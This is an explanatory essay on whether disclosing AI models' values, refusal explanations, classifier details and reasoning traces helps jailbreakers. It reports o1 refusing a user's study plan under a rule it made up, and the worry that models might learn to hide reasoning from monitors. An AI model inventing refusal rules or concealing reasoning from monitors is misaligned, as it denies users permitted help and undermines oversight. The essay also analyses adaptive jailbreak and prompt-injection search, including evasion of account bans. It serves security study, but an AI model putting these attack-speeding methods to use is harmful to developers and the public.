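# When transparency about a model's values helps attackers exploit it

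## What developers disclose and what attackers look for

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including requests for help with malware or biological weapons. They also disclose a good deal about how their models decide what to refuse. They publish the principles a model should follow, have the model give reasons when it declines, and sometimes show users the text it writes to itself before answering. Customers can use this material to find out why a request failed, and outside critics can use it to compare a model's conduct with its developer's promises. But people who want the model to break its rules can read the same material, and there is disagreement about how much it helps them and how developers should respond.

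Suppose a security engineer testing her employer's systems asks Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, about exploiting a flaw in some server software, and an attacker who wants to break into somebody else's systems asks nearly the same question. Both get the same reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for software developers, shows an example: an empty answer, the label "cyber", and the sentence "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The engineer now knows that the subject of her question triggered the refusal, not a fault in her code. She can send the question to another Claude model, or apply to a programme that, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, gives verified security professionals the company's most capable models with fewer interruptions. The attacker now knows that an automated filter for a particular policy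 area stopped the request, and can reword it to see whether the wording mattered. Anthropic can't explain the refusal only to the engineer, because at that moment it has no way to tell the two apart. A fuller explanation would probably be more useful to both.

### Four kinds of disclosure

"Transparency" here can refer to at least four kinds of information, and an argument that is sound for one may be wrong for another.

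A *values document* is a developer's statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. He reads the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character and virtue. The Spec also ranks its instructions. Root-level instructions come only from the Spec, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. A careful reader therefore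 learns what the model is meant to value and which rules it is meant to let users or context override.

*Enforcement detail* is information about how a developer applies its rules in practice. Much of it concerns *safety classifiers*, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as forbidden. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that scan both sides of a conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and says they sometimes block legitimate requests. A classifier typically gives each text a score and blocks it above some threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Enforcement detail includes this threshold, the classifier's rules, the triggers that set it off and the signals that lead a company to investigate an account. It also includes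 *system prompts*, the instructions that a developer or business places before the user's conversation, often where the user cannot see them. These may mix general principles with very specific orders about what to avoid.

Developers already publish some details of how they enforce their policies. Anthropic names the policy areas its classifiers cover, including cyber harm, biological harm and attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning. It also charges customers for certain refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says it chose the categories where it measures few false positives. This billing information also gives attackers a hint about which classifiers rarely flag innocent requests. Users can discover other details that are not in the documentation. For example, Anthropic does not publish each model's default routing, which sends refused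 requests to a fallback model, but every response includes the name of the model that produced it.

The *explanation of a refusal* goes to one person about one request, so it is the most immediately useful of the four to anyone deciding what to type next. It may be a category label, as in the engineer's case, or several paragraphs in the model's reply explaining what it will not do and what it would do instead. Sometimes there is none, as when Anthropic's software returns neither a category nor an explanation for a refusal that does not match a named policy area.

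A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes to itself before answering. *Raw* reasoning is the trace as the model wrote it, and *summarised* reasoning is a shorter account made for display. A trace can contain much that the final answer leaves out. The system card for o1 (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report released with the model, includes a case in which a user asked for a study plan to go with an application to a Chinese university. In its trace, o1 drifted from the role of study plans in admissions to universities' warnings about cheating with AI, and concluded that it must not write the text. It answered with a one-line refusal. OpenAI had no such policy; the model had made it up. The applicant could hardly have worked this out from the refusal alone. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 102,000 traces, all from test prompts, and it flagged 91 cases of this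 type.

The most important distinction here is probably between stating what a model values and stating how its developer detects a breach. "Do not help anyone build a biological weapon" is a value, and an attacker who reads it learns almost nothing, since anyone would have guessed it. The score at which a classifier blocks a question about growing bacteria is an enforcement detail. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax code but keep secret the formula that picks returns for audit. A developer could publish its entire values document without disclosing any thresholds. Explanations and traces are harder to classify because either can reveal enforcement details. An explanation might include the phrase that caused the refusal. A trace might show the model recalling a rule and weighing the user's request against it, which is possible for any model trained to reason about safety rules, as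 OpenAI's o1 was.

### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Developers look for jailbreaks through *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. For o1, OpenAI assembled four test sets: jailbreaks from real ChatGPT traffic, publicly known jailbreaks applied to its standard forbidden requests, jailbreaks from human red-teamers, and StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark of common attacks from the literature.

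The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge is often another language model, and a lenient judge can produce a very different rate from a strict one. The choice of attacks matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports safety instead of attack success, so higher scores are better. The older model, GPT-4o, scored 0.77 on the human red-teamers' jailbreaks but only 0.22 on StrongREJECT, where OpenAI counted just the most effective tenth of techniques for each request. The early version of o1, o1-preview, scored 0.96 and 0.84 on the same two tests.

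An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of *queries*, where a query is one message sent to the model and the reply received. If an attack works on 5% of queries and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 queries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of queries behind it. A defence that only makes attackers try more often may still be worth having if each attempt costs money or risks a ban.

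Real attempts are seldom independent, because attackers learn. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker changes the next attempt based on earlier replies or knowledge of the defence. Disclosure could matter for this kind of attack. It does not affect how well a fixed list of old jailbreaks works, because nobody adjusts the list after reading what the developer publishes. All four of OpenAI's test sets consisted of known jailbreaks. The results are a fair measure of how well o1 resisted methods already in circulation, but almost nothing can be learned from them about how much an attacker would gain from reading a rule, an explanation or a trace.

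### What an outside attacker can normally see

Most attackers have the same access as any paying customer. They can send messages through a chat app or an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) and read the responses. Anthropic's API responses show whether a classifier refused the request, usually under which category, whether the refusal came before any output or partway through, and which model finally answered. OpenAI's API reports exactly how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model used for reasoning, but withholds the reasoning text. Attackers can also read the values documents and technical documentation, and share what they learn with each other.

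Attackers normally lack the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the classifier's scores and thresholds, the raw trace, the monitoring signals, and the system prompts of businesses that keep them private. They may guess at some of these by sending queries and studying the pattern of refusals. If a defence would fail if attackers knew one of these facts, its developer is practising *security by obscurity*, which means relying on attackers not knowing how the defence works. A defence can also rely on secrecy only in part. For example, a classifier might stop most attacks from people who have studied it and a somewhat larger share from people who have not.

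Developers of open-weight models release the weights for anyone to download. A person who runs such a model on their own machine sees everything it writes, including the trace, and can retrain it to refuse less. The model runs without classifiers unless that person adds them.

### What developers have shown since 2024

OpenAI set the pattern for closed models when it released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. It showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning, citing, among other things, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. It acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages. The announcement did include several reasoning traces as demonstrations. API customers still paid for the hidden text, which the programmer Simon Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

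Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek did the opposite with DeepSeek-R1, releasing the model with open weights and displaying its full trace in the chat app. Users could for the first time read a widely used reasoning model's long deliberations, including those over requests it went on to refuse.

Anthropic followed on February 24, 2025, announcing in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would show its raw thinking as a research preview. The company hoped this would help users check answers, but warned that malicious actors might use the visible thinking to build better jailbreaks. It encrypted any part of the thinking that contained potentially harmful material, for example on child safety, cyber attacks or dangerous weapons, and expected to do so rarely. In those cases, the user saw a notice that "the rest of the thought process is not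 available for this response", though the model could still use the hidden passage to work out its answer.

Anthropic stopped showing raw reasoning in stages. With the Claude 4 models, later in 2025, it began using a smaller model to condense long traces. Only about 5% of traces were long enough to need this, and users saw the rest in full. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, no display setting now returns the raw chain of thought. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return a summary by default. Newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary, which a different model writes. Anthropic gives faster responses as the main benefit of the empty default, and a developer can reverse it with one setting, so it doesn't keep the summary secret. The ban on raw traces is much stricter. Anthropic says its summaries prevent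 misuse, and a customer who tries to get round the ban by asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may receive a classifier refusal with its own category.

In late 2026 the other leading closed developers do much the same. OpenAI's documentation, which covers its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra, describes reasoning tokens that customers pay for but cannot see. Software can pass the reasoning back to the model in a later request, but only in a form the customer cannot read. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes summaries of the model's thoughts but no access to the raw text. Open-weight models remain the exception, even those from companies that hide their closed models' reasoning. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks why the API has a field for raw reasoning if OpenAI never supplies any. The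 field exists for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, which gives full access to its reasoning.

By contrast, the leading closed developers have said more about what their models should value. Anthropic published a first constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. By February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI intended the document to cover every reason for which its models should refuse a request. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argued that increasingly capable and widely used systems need a clear public framework for their behaviour. Some laws now also require developers to publish parts of their safety policies. Over roughly the same two years, Anthropic, which had shown the most of how a model reasons, stopped doing so.

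Developers disclose system prompts less consistently. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its own Claude apps in August 2024. xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change caused Grok to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Businesses that build products on these models write their own system prompts, which users usually have no official way to read.

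## The case for withholding

The case for withholding is about enforcement detail, explanations of refusals and, above all, reasoning traces. The leading closed developers don't argue for hiding what their models value. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised users of its own products "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, though it added that the public version might not include every detail. Developers have argued most openly about traces, probably because customers pay for that text and want to know why they can't read it.

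### The reasons developers give

In 2024 OpenAI gave monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage as reasons for hiding o1-preview's raw reasoning, but it explained only monitoring at any length. The company hoped one day to check traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. This can work only if the trace reflects what the model is doing, so OpenAI said "the model must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". It decided not to train the traces to comply with its policies, because a model trained that way might learn to hide manipulation from the monitor by writing respectable traces. But a trace without that training can contain things the model would never put in an answer, such as a draft of a dangerous reply that it goes on to reject, and OpenAI did not want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought.

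Secrecy is a side effect in this argument. OpenAI could monitor the traces just as well if they were public, but a developer that displayed every trace would get complaints about the offensive or alarming ones. It would then be tempted to train those passages away, which would spoil the monitoring. Hiding the traces lets OpenAI leave them as they are. Monitoring was mostly a plan in 2024, but OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* now lists it among the company's layers of defence.

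OpenAI was worried about a model that might deceive its users, and its announcement did not cite jailbreaks or other exploitation by users as a reason to hide the traces. It also didn't explain "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. The 2025 Model Spec, since superseded, gave much the same account: OpenAI hid the chain of thought because it might include unaligned content, "as well as for competitive reasons".

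If a developer shows the reasoning trace and removes only the harmful passages, attackers can use the gaps to learn which wordings lead the model to a sensitive subject. Anthropic withheld passages in roughly this way with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, encrypting the parts it judged dangerous. Giving everyone a summary, whatever the subject, avoids such an obvious pattern.

In February 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning could help people jailbreak it. Anthropic also raised a "much more speculative" concern that models might learn during training that their thoughts would be shown, and begin to think less predictably or hide some of their thoughts. It said both concerns would be "particularly acute for future, more capable versions of Claude" and promised to weigh the pros and cons again for later releases.

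Anthropic later said it had moved to summaries to prevent misuse, but neither its *Extended thinking*, the documentation for the Claude 4 models, nor its current documentation says what kind. Anthropic's most detailed explanation since the 2025 announcement concerns something other than jailbreaks, which a reader of that announcement would naturally think of.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 support article, says the company encrypts reasoning to prevent *distillation*, the training of another model on Claude's outputs without permission. According to Anthropic, distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and especially want the reasoning. The company has therefore begun checking that customers return encrypted reasoning with the conversation that produced it. The check applies to new accounts on several models and to all accounts on Claude Fable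 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's argument is partly about safety, since a model trained this way can acquire Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. But a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop competitors from copying its most expensive product.

Only some of these reasons are about security. Anthropic's warning about jailbreaks clearly is. OpenAI's wish to monitor its models is a safety reason, though it has little to do with attackers. Competitive advantage is a commercial reason, and user experience is a product reason. Preventing distillation serves both safety and commerce. Most readers would probably agree that hiding unaligned content does too, since that content could harm a user or embarrass the company.

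Developers have both commercial and security reasons to hide traces, so the decision to hide them is weak evidence that developers have found them dangerous. It isn't evidence against the security argument either, which has to be judged on its merits.

### An attack as a search

An attacker rarely knows in advance which input will work, so an attack is a search through possible inputs. Each failed attempt produces a reply that gives the attacker some information about why the attempt failed or how close it came. A good attacker uses that information to choose the next attempt. The more useful information each reply contains, the fewer attempts the search takes. Anything a developer adds to a reply, such as a category label, a reason or a trace, can therefore shorten the search, even if the model is exactly as good at refusing as before.

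Suppose that just one of 1,024 phrasings gets past a model's refusal. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed has to try them one at a time, which takes about 512 attempts on average. If each reply also showed which half of the remaining phrasings contained the working one, the attacker could find the same weakness in ten attempts, about fifty times faster. Real replies fall somewhere between these extremes.

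This argument applies even when a trace gives away no secret. A trace that shows the model deliberating at length over one wording and rejecting another immediately gives an attacker a hint, and the attacker can combine many such hints. Partial secrecy also helps. A developer that hides the trace but still returns a category label reduces the information in each reply, which should slow attacks in proportion.

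Only information about what would work counts, however. The single word "cyber" may help an attacker more than a 2,000-word trace that restates the question. The argument also applies differently to values documents, because an attacker reads them once, before the search begins, but gets explanations and traces with every attempt. If a document let the attacker rule out half of the 1,024 phrasings, the attacker would need nine replies instead of ten when replies were very informative, but about 256 fewer attempts when they were not. A developer that tells users almost nothing in its replies therefore has more reason to worry about what it publishes elsewhere, if the published text rules anything out.

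### *Bits Leaked per Query*

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to turn this argument into a formula and test it. They treat the exchange between attacker and model as a channel. The attacker wants to learn a target fact, T, and each query produces an observation, Z. The leak per query is the *mutual information* I(Z;T), the average number of bits by which one observation reduces uncertainty about the target. A reply that settles a yes-or-no question with even odds leaks one bit, and an unrelated reply leaks none.

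Their rule for the number of queries N is

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate. At ε = 0.01, meaning that the attacker wants to be 99% sure of success, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.64. The table works this out for three leaks chosen to match the sizes of the paper's results. To give a sense of scale, it also shows how reliable a hint about an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would have to be to leak the same amount.

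| Leak per query | Equivalent hint | Queries under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0066 bits | right about 55% of the time | about 1,000 |
| 0.066 bits | right about 65% of the time | about 100 |
| 0.22 bits | right about 77% of the time | about 30 |

Even small leaks matter under this rule. An attacker whose hint is right 77% of the time needs only about a thirtieth as many queries as one whose hint is right 55% of the time, even though the better hint is still wrong nearly a quarter of the time. Increasing the attacker's certainty by reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of queries.

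Kaneko and Baldwin used seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They studied three types of attack: jailbreaks, attempts to recover a hidden system prompt, and "relearning" attacks, which try to recover text the researchers had made a model forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities (the model's estimates of how likely each fragment of text was), the answer with the reasoning, or all three together. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries.

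Attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. When the researchers plotted queries against leakage on logarithmic scales, adaptive attacks had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 for the seven models. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, as the rule predicts. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of instructions, the slopes ran from −0.32 to 0.26, so leakage had no consistent relation to the number of queries needed. We would expect this from the search argument, because an attacker who ignores the replies gains nothing from more informative ones.

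The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Kaneko and Baldwin describe a fall from about a thousand queries to a few dozen in their abstract, roughly one order of magnitude in their results, and "thousands of queries to tens" in their conclusion. They also write in the abstract that a modest increase in disclosure "collapses the attack cost from quadratic to logarithmic". That doesn't follow from the rule, under which ten times the leak only reduces the queries to a tenth for a given ε.

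The researchers also found a way to reduce leakage while still showing users the same kinds of information. Language models choose their words partly at random, and when the researchers turned the randomness down, replies leaked less and attacks took longer. Developers could do the same, although less varied answers might be worse.

### Where the proof fails

Kaneko and Baldwin's rule, which they present as a lower limit that no attacker can beat, is false as stated for a yes-or-no target. Suppose the two answers are equally likely and the first reply reveals the correct one. That reply leaks 1 bit, and the attacker needs only one query. At ε = 0.01, the rule gives a minimum of 6.64 queries, or seven in practice, because it requires the attacker to collect 6.64 bits about a question with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

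The mistake comes late in the proof, which begins with Fano's inequality. This standard result implies that the information an attacker must collect is at least the initial uncertainty about the target minus the uncertainty that can remain at the tolerated error rate. Kaneko and Baldwin show that the remaining uncertainty is smaller than log₂(1/ε), but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the attacker must collect at least log₂(1/ε). Done correctly, the subtraction gives a lower limit of about 0.92/I queries for an evenly balanced yes-or-no target at ε = 0.01. For the leaks in the table, that is 140, 14 and 5 queries instead of 1,000, 100 and 30. More leakage still means fewer queries, but the guaranteed minimum is about seven times lower. A developer who used the published formula to set a query limit would overestimate its safety margin by that factor.

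The error matters most for jailbreaks, because Kaneko and Baldwin treat jailbreak success as a yes-or-no flag. Their separate limit for targets with many possible values is sound. If a hidden system prompt is one of K equally likely texts, the attacker needs at least ((1 − ε) log₂K − 1)/I queries. With about a million candidates and a leak of 0.22 bits, this comes to 86 queries. Their measurements don't let us apply this limit to jailbreaks, even if we treat a jailbreak as a search among many phrasings. That description is more natural, since a jailbreaker wants to find an input that works rather than infer a flag, but the relevant leak would then be information about *which* phrasing works, and Kaneko and Baldwin measured information about whether an attempt succeeded.

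Their other theorem holds if a different quantity replaces mutual information. It concerns a sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald set out in the 1940s. The attacker keeps a running score of the evidence for "yes" against "no", updates it after every reply, and stops when it passes a threshold. The average number of queries is then about log₂(1/ε)/D, where D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the replies expected if the answer is yes and those expected if it is no. D is the average weight of evidence that one reply provides for the true answer. Unlike mutual information about a yes-or-no question, D has no upper limit. If a single reply is conclusive, D is infinite and one query is enough, so the counterexample no longer applies.

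In the main text, Kaneko and Baldwin treat D and mutual information as differing only by a factor between one and two. That can't be right in general, because mutual information has a ceiling and D doesn't. Their appendix defines "mutual information" as the average weight of evidence, so it actually proves the result for D. For weak hints, D is roughly four times the mutual information, so the distinction changes the numbers more than the pattern. With the hints in the table, a sequential test would need about 250, 25 and 7 queries.

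The measurements don't depend on either theorem. The number of queries adaptive attackers needed was roughly inversely proportional to how much they saw. It is a little puzzling that the results lie so near the published line, since that line isn't a true limit for jailbreaks and the attack methods were not designed as optimal tests. The leakage figures are estimated lower bounds on the mutual information, produced by a small language model trained for the purpose, so the true leaks may be larger.

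There are also practical reasons to be cautious about applying the numbers to current products. None of the seven models is near the frontier in late 2026, and the OLMo models are small. Only DeepSeek-R1 was built to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models produced their "thinking" because the researchers asked them to work step by step, so the text was closer to a long answer than to the hidden trace of a modern reasoning model. That request may also have changed how those models responded, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of requesting it. One of the two adaptive methods relies on calculations that normally require access to a model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

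The judge was also lenient, since it counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response as belonging to any harmful category. Such a classifier can detect that a text is about violence, for example, but it doesn't check whether the instructions in it would work. Some of the successes after a few dozen queries may therefore have been alarming text that was useless to an attacker. The paper is decent evidence that richer replies speed up adaptive attacks on models of this kind, but much weaker evidence that showing a current model's reasoning would cut the number of queries an attack needs by a factor of thirty. Studies that build jailbreaks from real reasoning traces test that claim more directly.

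### What extra attempts cost an attacker

Making attackers send extra queries offers no protection if queries are free and unlimited, but a developer can charge for them, limit them, or close accounts that show suspicious patterns. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* reported in September 2024 that people who asked o1 about its hidden reasoning risked a ban from ChatGPT.

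Suppose each attempt carries an independent 2% chance of closing the attacker's account. The chance of surviving N attempts is then 0.98 to the power N, which is about 55% for 30 attempts, 13% for 100, and two in a billion for 1,000. This is probably the best version of the case for withholding. If hiding the reasoning raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from 30 to 1,000, the same 2% detection rate turns a likely success into a near-certain failure, even if the model is no harder to fool.

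However, attackers can open more than one account, and they can use what they learned on a closed account to continue on the next. At a 2% chance of losing the account per attempt, an attacker loses 20 accounts on average over 1,000 attempts, two over 100, and fewer than one over 30. If a replacement account costs $10, hiding the reasoning has raised the expected bill from about $6 to $200. That would deter somebody who is merely curious, but hardly a criminal group. The thousands of fake accounts Anthropic mentions were used for distillation, where the rewards are larger, but they show that determined people can get accounts in bulk.

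Defenders of withholding can reply that developers can make accounts harder to replace. If a developer can link an attacker's accounts and close them together, the attacker is no better off than with one account. Anthropic says it introduced its checks on new accounts first because most distillation-related abuse comes from them. On several models it also prevents one account from using encrypted reasoning that an unlinked account produced, partly so that distillers can't carry their material over after a ban. This works because distillers need the encrypted text, whereas a jailbreaker needs only notes on what has worked so far, which no developer can confiscate. A jailbreaker can also share a successful jailbreak, so that others can use it without repeating the search, at least until the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

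Withholding explanations and banning accounts can also harm honest users. The security engineer who asks Claude about a flaw in her employer's server software sends queries that look much like an attacker's. If each query carries the same 2% risk of losing her account, she has a 45% chance of losing it within 30 queries. Without explanations for refusals, she may need more queries to learn what she is allowed to ask. Anthropic could lower the risk to 0.2%, which would give her about a 94% chance of keeping her account through 30 queries. But an attacker with a single account who can't see the reasoning would then have about a 14% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, up from practically zero.

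## The case for publishing

People who want developers to publish more usually argue from a rule of cryptography that engineers shorten to "no security through obscurity". The original rule is narrower than this phrase, which makes openness sound like a requirement in itself. The rule is a much better argument for publishing a model's values than for publishing a classifier's thresholds.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

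In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key, which is the short piece of information that the correspondents share. His third requirement is that they must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will.

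Kerckhoffs had a practical reason. The French army used a code dictionary, and if many officers carried copies, the enemy could capture one in any engagement. The army would then have to write a new dictionary, which is much harder than choosing a new key. Kerckhoffs also thought the French placed far too much confidence in some ciphers, partly because hardly anyone had seriously studied how to break them. During the Russo-Turkish war, the French war ministry received a coded dispatch on a Sunday when the head of its cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it, and his son read the message within hours.

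Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's design is sound if messages stay safe even when the enemy has everything except the key. The principle doesn't require publication, so an army with a sound design could still lock its cipher machines away. Kerckhoffs did want the army to teach its method openly in military schools, even if neighbouring countries copied it, but for a separate reason. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes with their own. Much of the modern case for openness resembles this argument about learning.

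Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the second and third requirements to any security system. Every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. People often forget that secrets should be easy to replace, as Gantmann and Akhawe complain in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. This matters a great deal for AI developers, who can adjust a classifier's threshold fairly easily but must retrain a model to replace its values. Values are also hard to hide, since the model acts on them in every conversation, so they are about the worst secret a defence could depend on. A threshold is a better one, and hiding it is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, provided the defence doesn't collapse when somebody works it out.

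### From software to AI models

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers can learn from decades of argument about secrecy in computer security. They accept that hiding a system's design may make it harder to attack if engineers have also built in every good protection they know, because attackers first have to find out how the system works. But they object that engineers who are used to secrecy come to rely on it, and outsiders can't warn them that the underlying protections are weak. Attackers may also learn of a flaw long before most defenders do, as Bellovin and Bush (2002) warned in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*.

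Hall and colleagues draw three lessons from security. One concerns *threat models*, in which engineers state which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which it doesn't try to stop. They think AI researchers have neglected the last part. Ideally, anyone who thought of a new threat could check a short specification to see whether the system covers it. For example, a hospital that builds a service on a language model needs to know whether the developer's classifiers look only for help with weapons or also for, say, dangerous advice about doses. The hospital can't guard against a gap that nobody has told it about. Publishing a list of what a defence doesn't cover also helps attackers find the gaps, as supporters of withholding can object, but the same is true of ordinary software.

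Many people looking at a system will find more of its faults than its makers can. Software companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and the American standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers through public competitions in which anyone may attack the candidates. Outside review works less well for AI models, because nobody can find a flaw by reading a model's billions of weights the way a programmer can find a faulty line in source code. But a values document is ordinary text, so outsiders can look for contradictions in it and compare it with what the model does. When o1 refused to write an applicant's study plan because of a policy it had made up, OpenAI could identify the mistake because it knew its own policies. The applicant could have identified it only with a complete public list of reasons for refusal, which is what OpenAI later intended the Model Spec to be.

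Publication doesn't produce this scrutiny by itself. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the problems found. They add that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the necessary research. A company that publishes its model's values but bans people for checking them keeps much of the protection from criticism that secrecy would give it.

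The last lesson Hall and colleagues draw is about public trust. Most people can't judge encryption or AI for themselves, even with a good explanation, and many can't avoid either because an employer or a government office has made the choice for them. They depend on researchers, standards bodies and regulators to check these systems. This is at least as true of AI as of encryption, but it shows only that someone independent must be able to inspect the system, and a developer that withholds details could allow that under a confidentiality agreement. Hall and colleagues don't ask developers to disclose every detail, and their argument from trust doesn't by itself justify publication.

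They also raise a problem that, as far as they know, has no good counterpart in security. Many AI systems optimise a measure that stands in for what their designers want, and people who know the measure can game it. Hiding the measure leaves outsiders with a poor understanding of the system, but revealing it may make the system less effective. This is a large concession, because a classifier's score is such a measure.

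### No secret key, no clean patch

Cryptographers can safely publish a cipher's design because its key stays secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks. And if they choose keys at random, they can calculate how much work an attacker needs to guess one. A 128-bit key, a common size, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. An attacker searching 1,024 phrasings for one that gets past a model is doing the equivalent of guessing a ten-bit key, and the model's replies may show when the search is getting closer.

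Kerckhoffs's principle, strictly applied, requires a system to stay secure even when everything except its key is public. Current language models fail this test because they have no secret that works like a key. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, and the developer can't cheaply replace them after a theft. A developer that published everything could not expect its defences to hold, so we can't use the principle to show that publishing everything would be safe.

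The Princeton post gives an example of security without a key. A navy can't encrypt a troopship as it would a message, so it has to hide the route. An AI developer that hides its classifier thresholds is in a weaker position, because a ship's route has to stay secret for only one voyage and the enemy can't query the ship thousands of times to find it. The post was a reply to the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that secrecy helps little when attackers can easily probe a system and more when probing is difficult or impossible. A chatbot answers questions all day, so it is fairly easy to probe unless the developer limits queries and bans attackers. The value of a hidden threshold therefore depends on how well those measures work.

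Flaws are also harder to fix reliably in models than in software. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor fixes it, and the finder then publishes. A good fix removes the flaw, but training a model to resist a known attack may not protect it against the next one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined a model trained to resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. A standard set of known attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but when Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks, the success rate was 96%.

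Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than cybersecurity, because vulnerabilities in both biosecurity and AI are hard to fix. If nobody can fix a flaw soon, publishing it mostly helps attackers. This is probably the best objection to copying the software norm, and it is a good reason to delay publishing a working jailbreak. It is a much weaker objection to publishing values, because a rule such as "Do not help anyone build a biological weapon" isn't a flaw.

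### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose search methods not adapted to the defence. Using adaptive attacks and plenty of computing power, Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people together succeeded in every scenario they tried, even with limited information about the target, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none of them.

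Attackers in the new tests knew more about the defence than those in the old tests, but they also worked harder and learned from their failures. One comparison isolates the effect of knowledge. It tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden instruction. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the MELON paper and its code.

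MELON stopped only 24% of attacks even while its secret was safe, which supports the case for publishing. But that share fell to 5% once the secret was lost, so most of the limited protection came from secrecy, which supports withholding. This is a single comparison on a weak defence, so it doesn't show how much protection a strong one would lose.

It does show why developers should test against attackers who know the defence. A developer usually can't tell when a secret has leaked, so if it has tested only against uninformed attackers, its 24% may already have fallen to 5%. A test against informed attackers gives a figure that a leak shouldn't make much worse. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise AI companies to give human red-teamers the details of any defences in the system.

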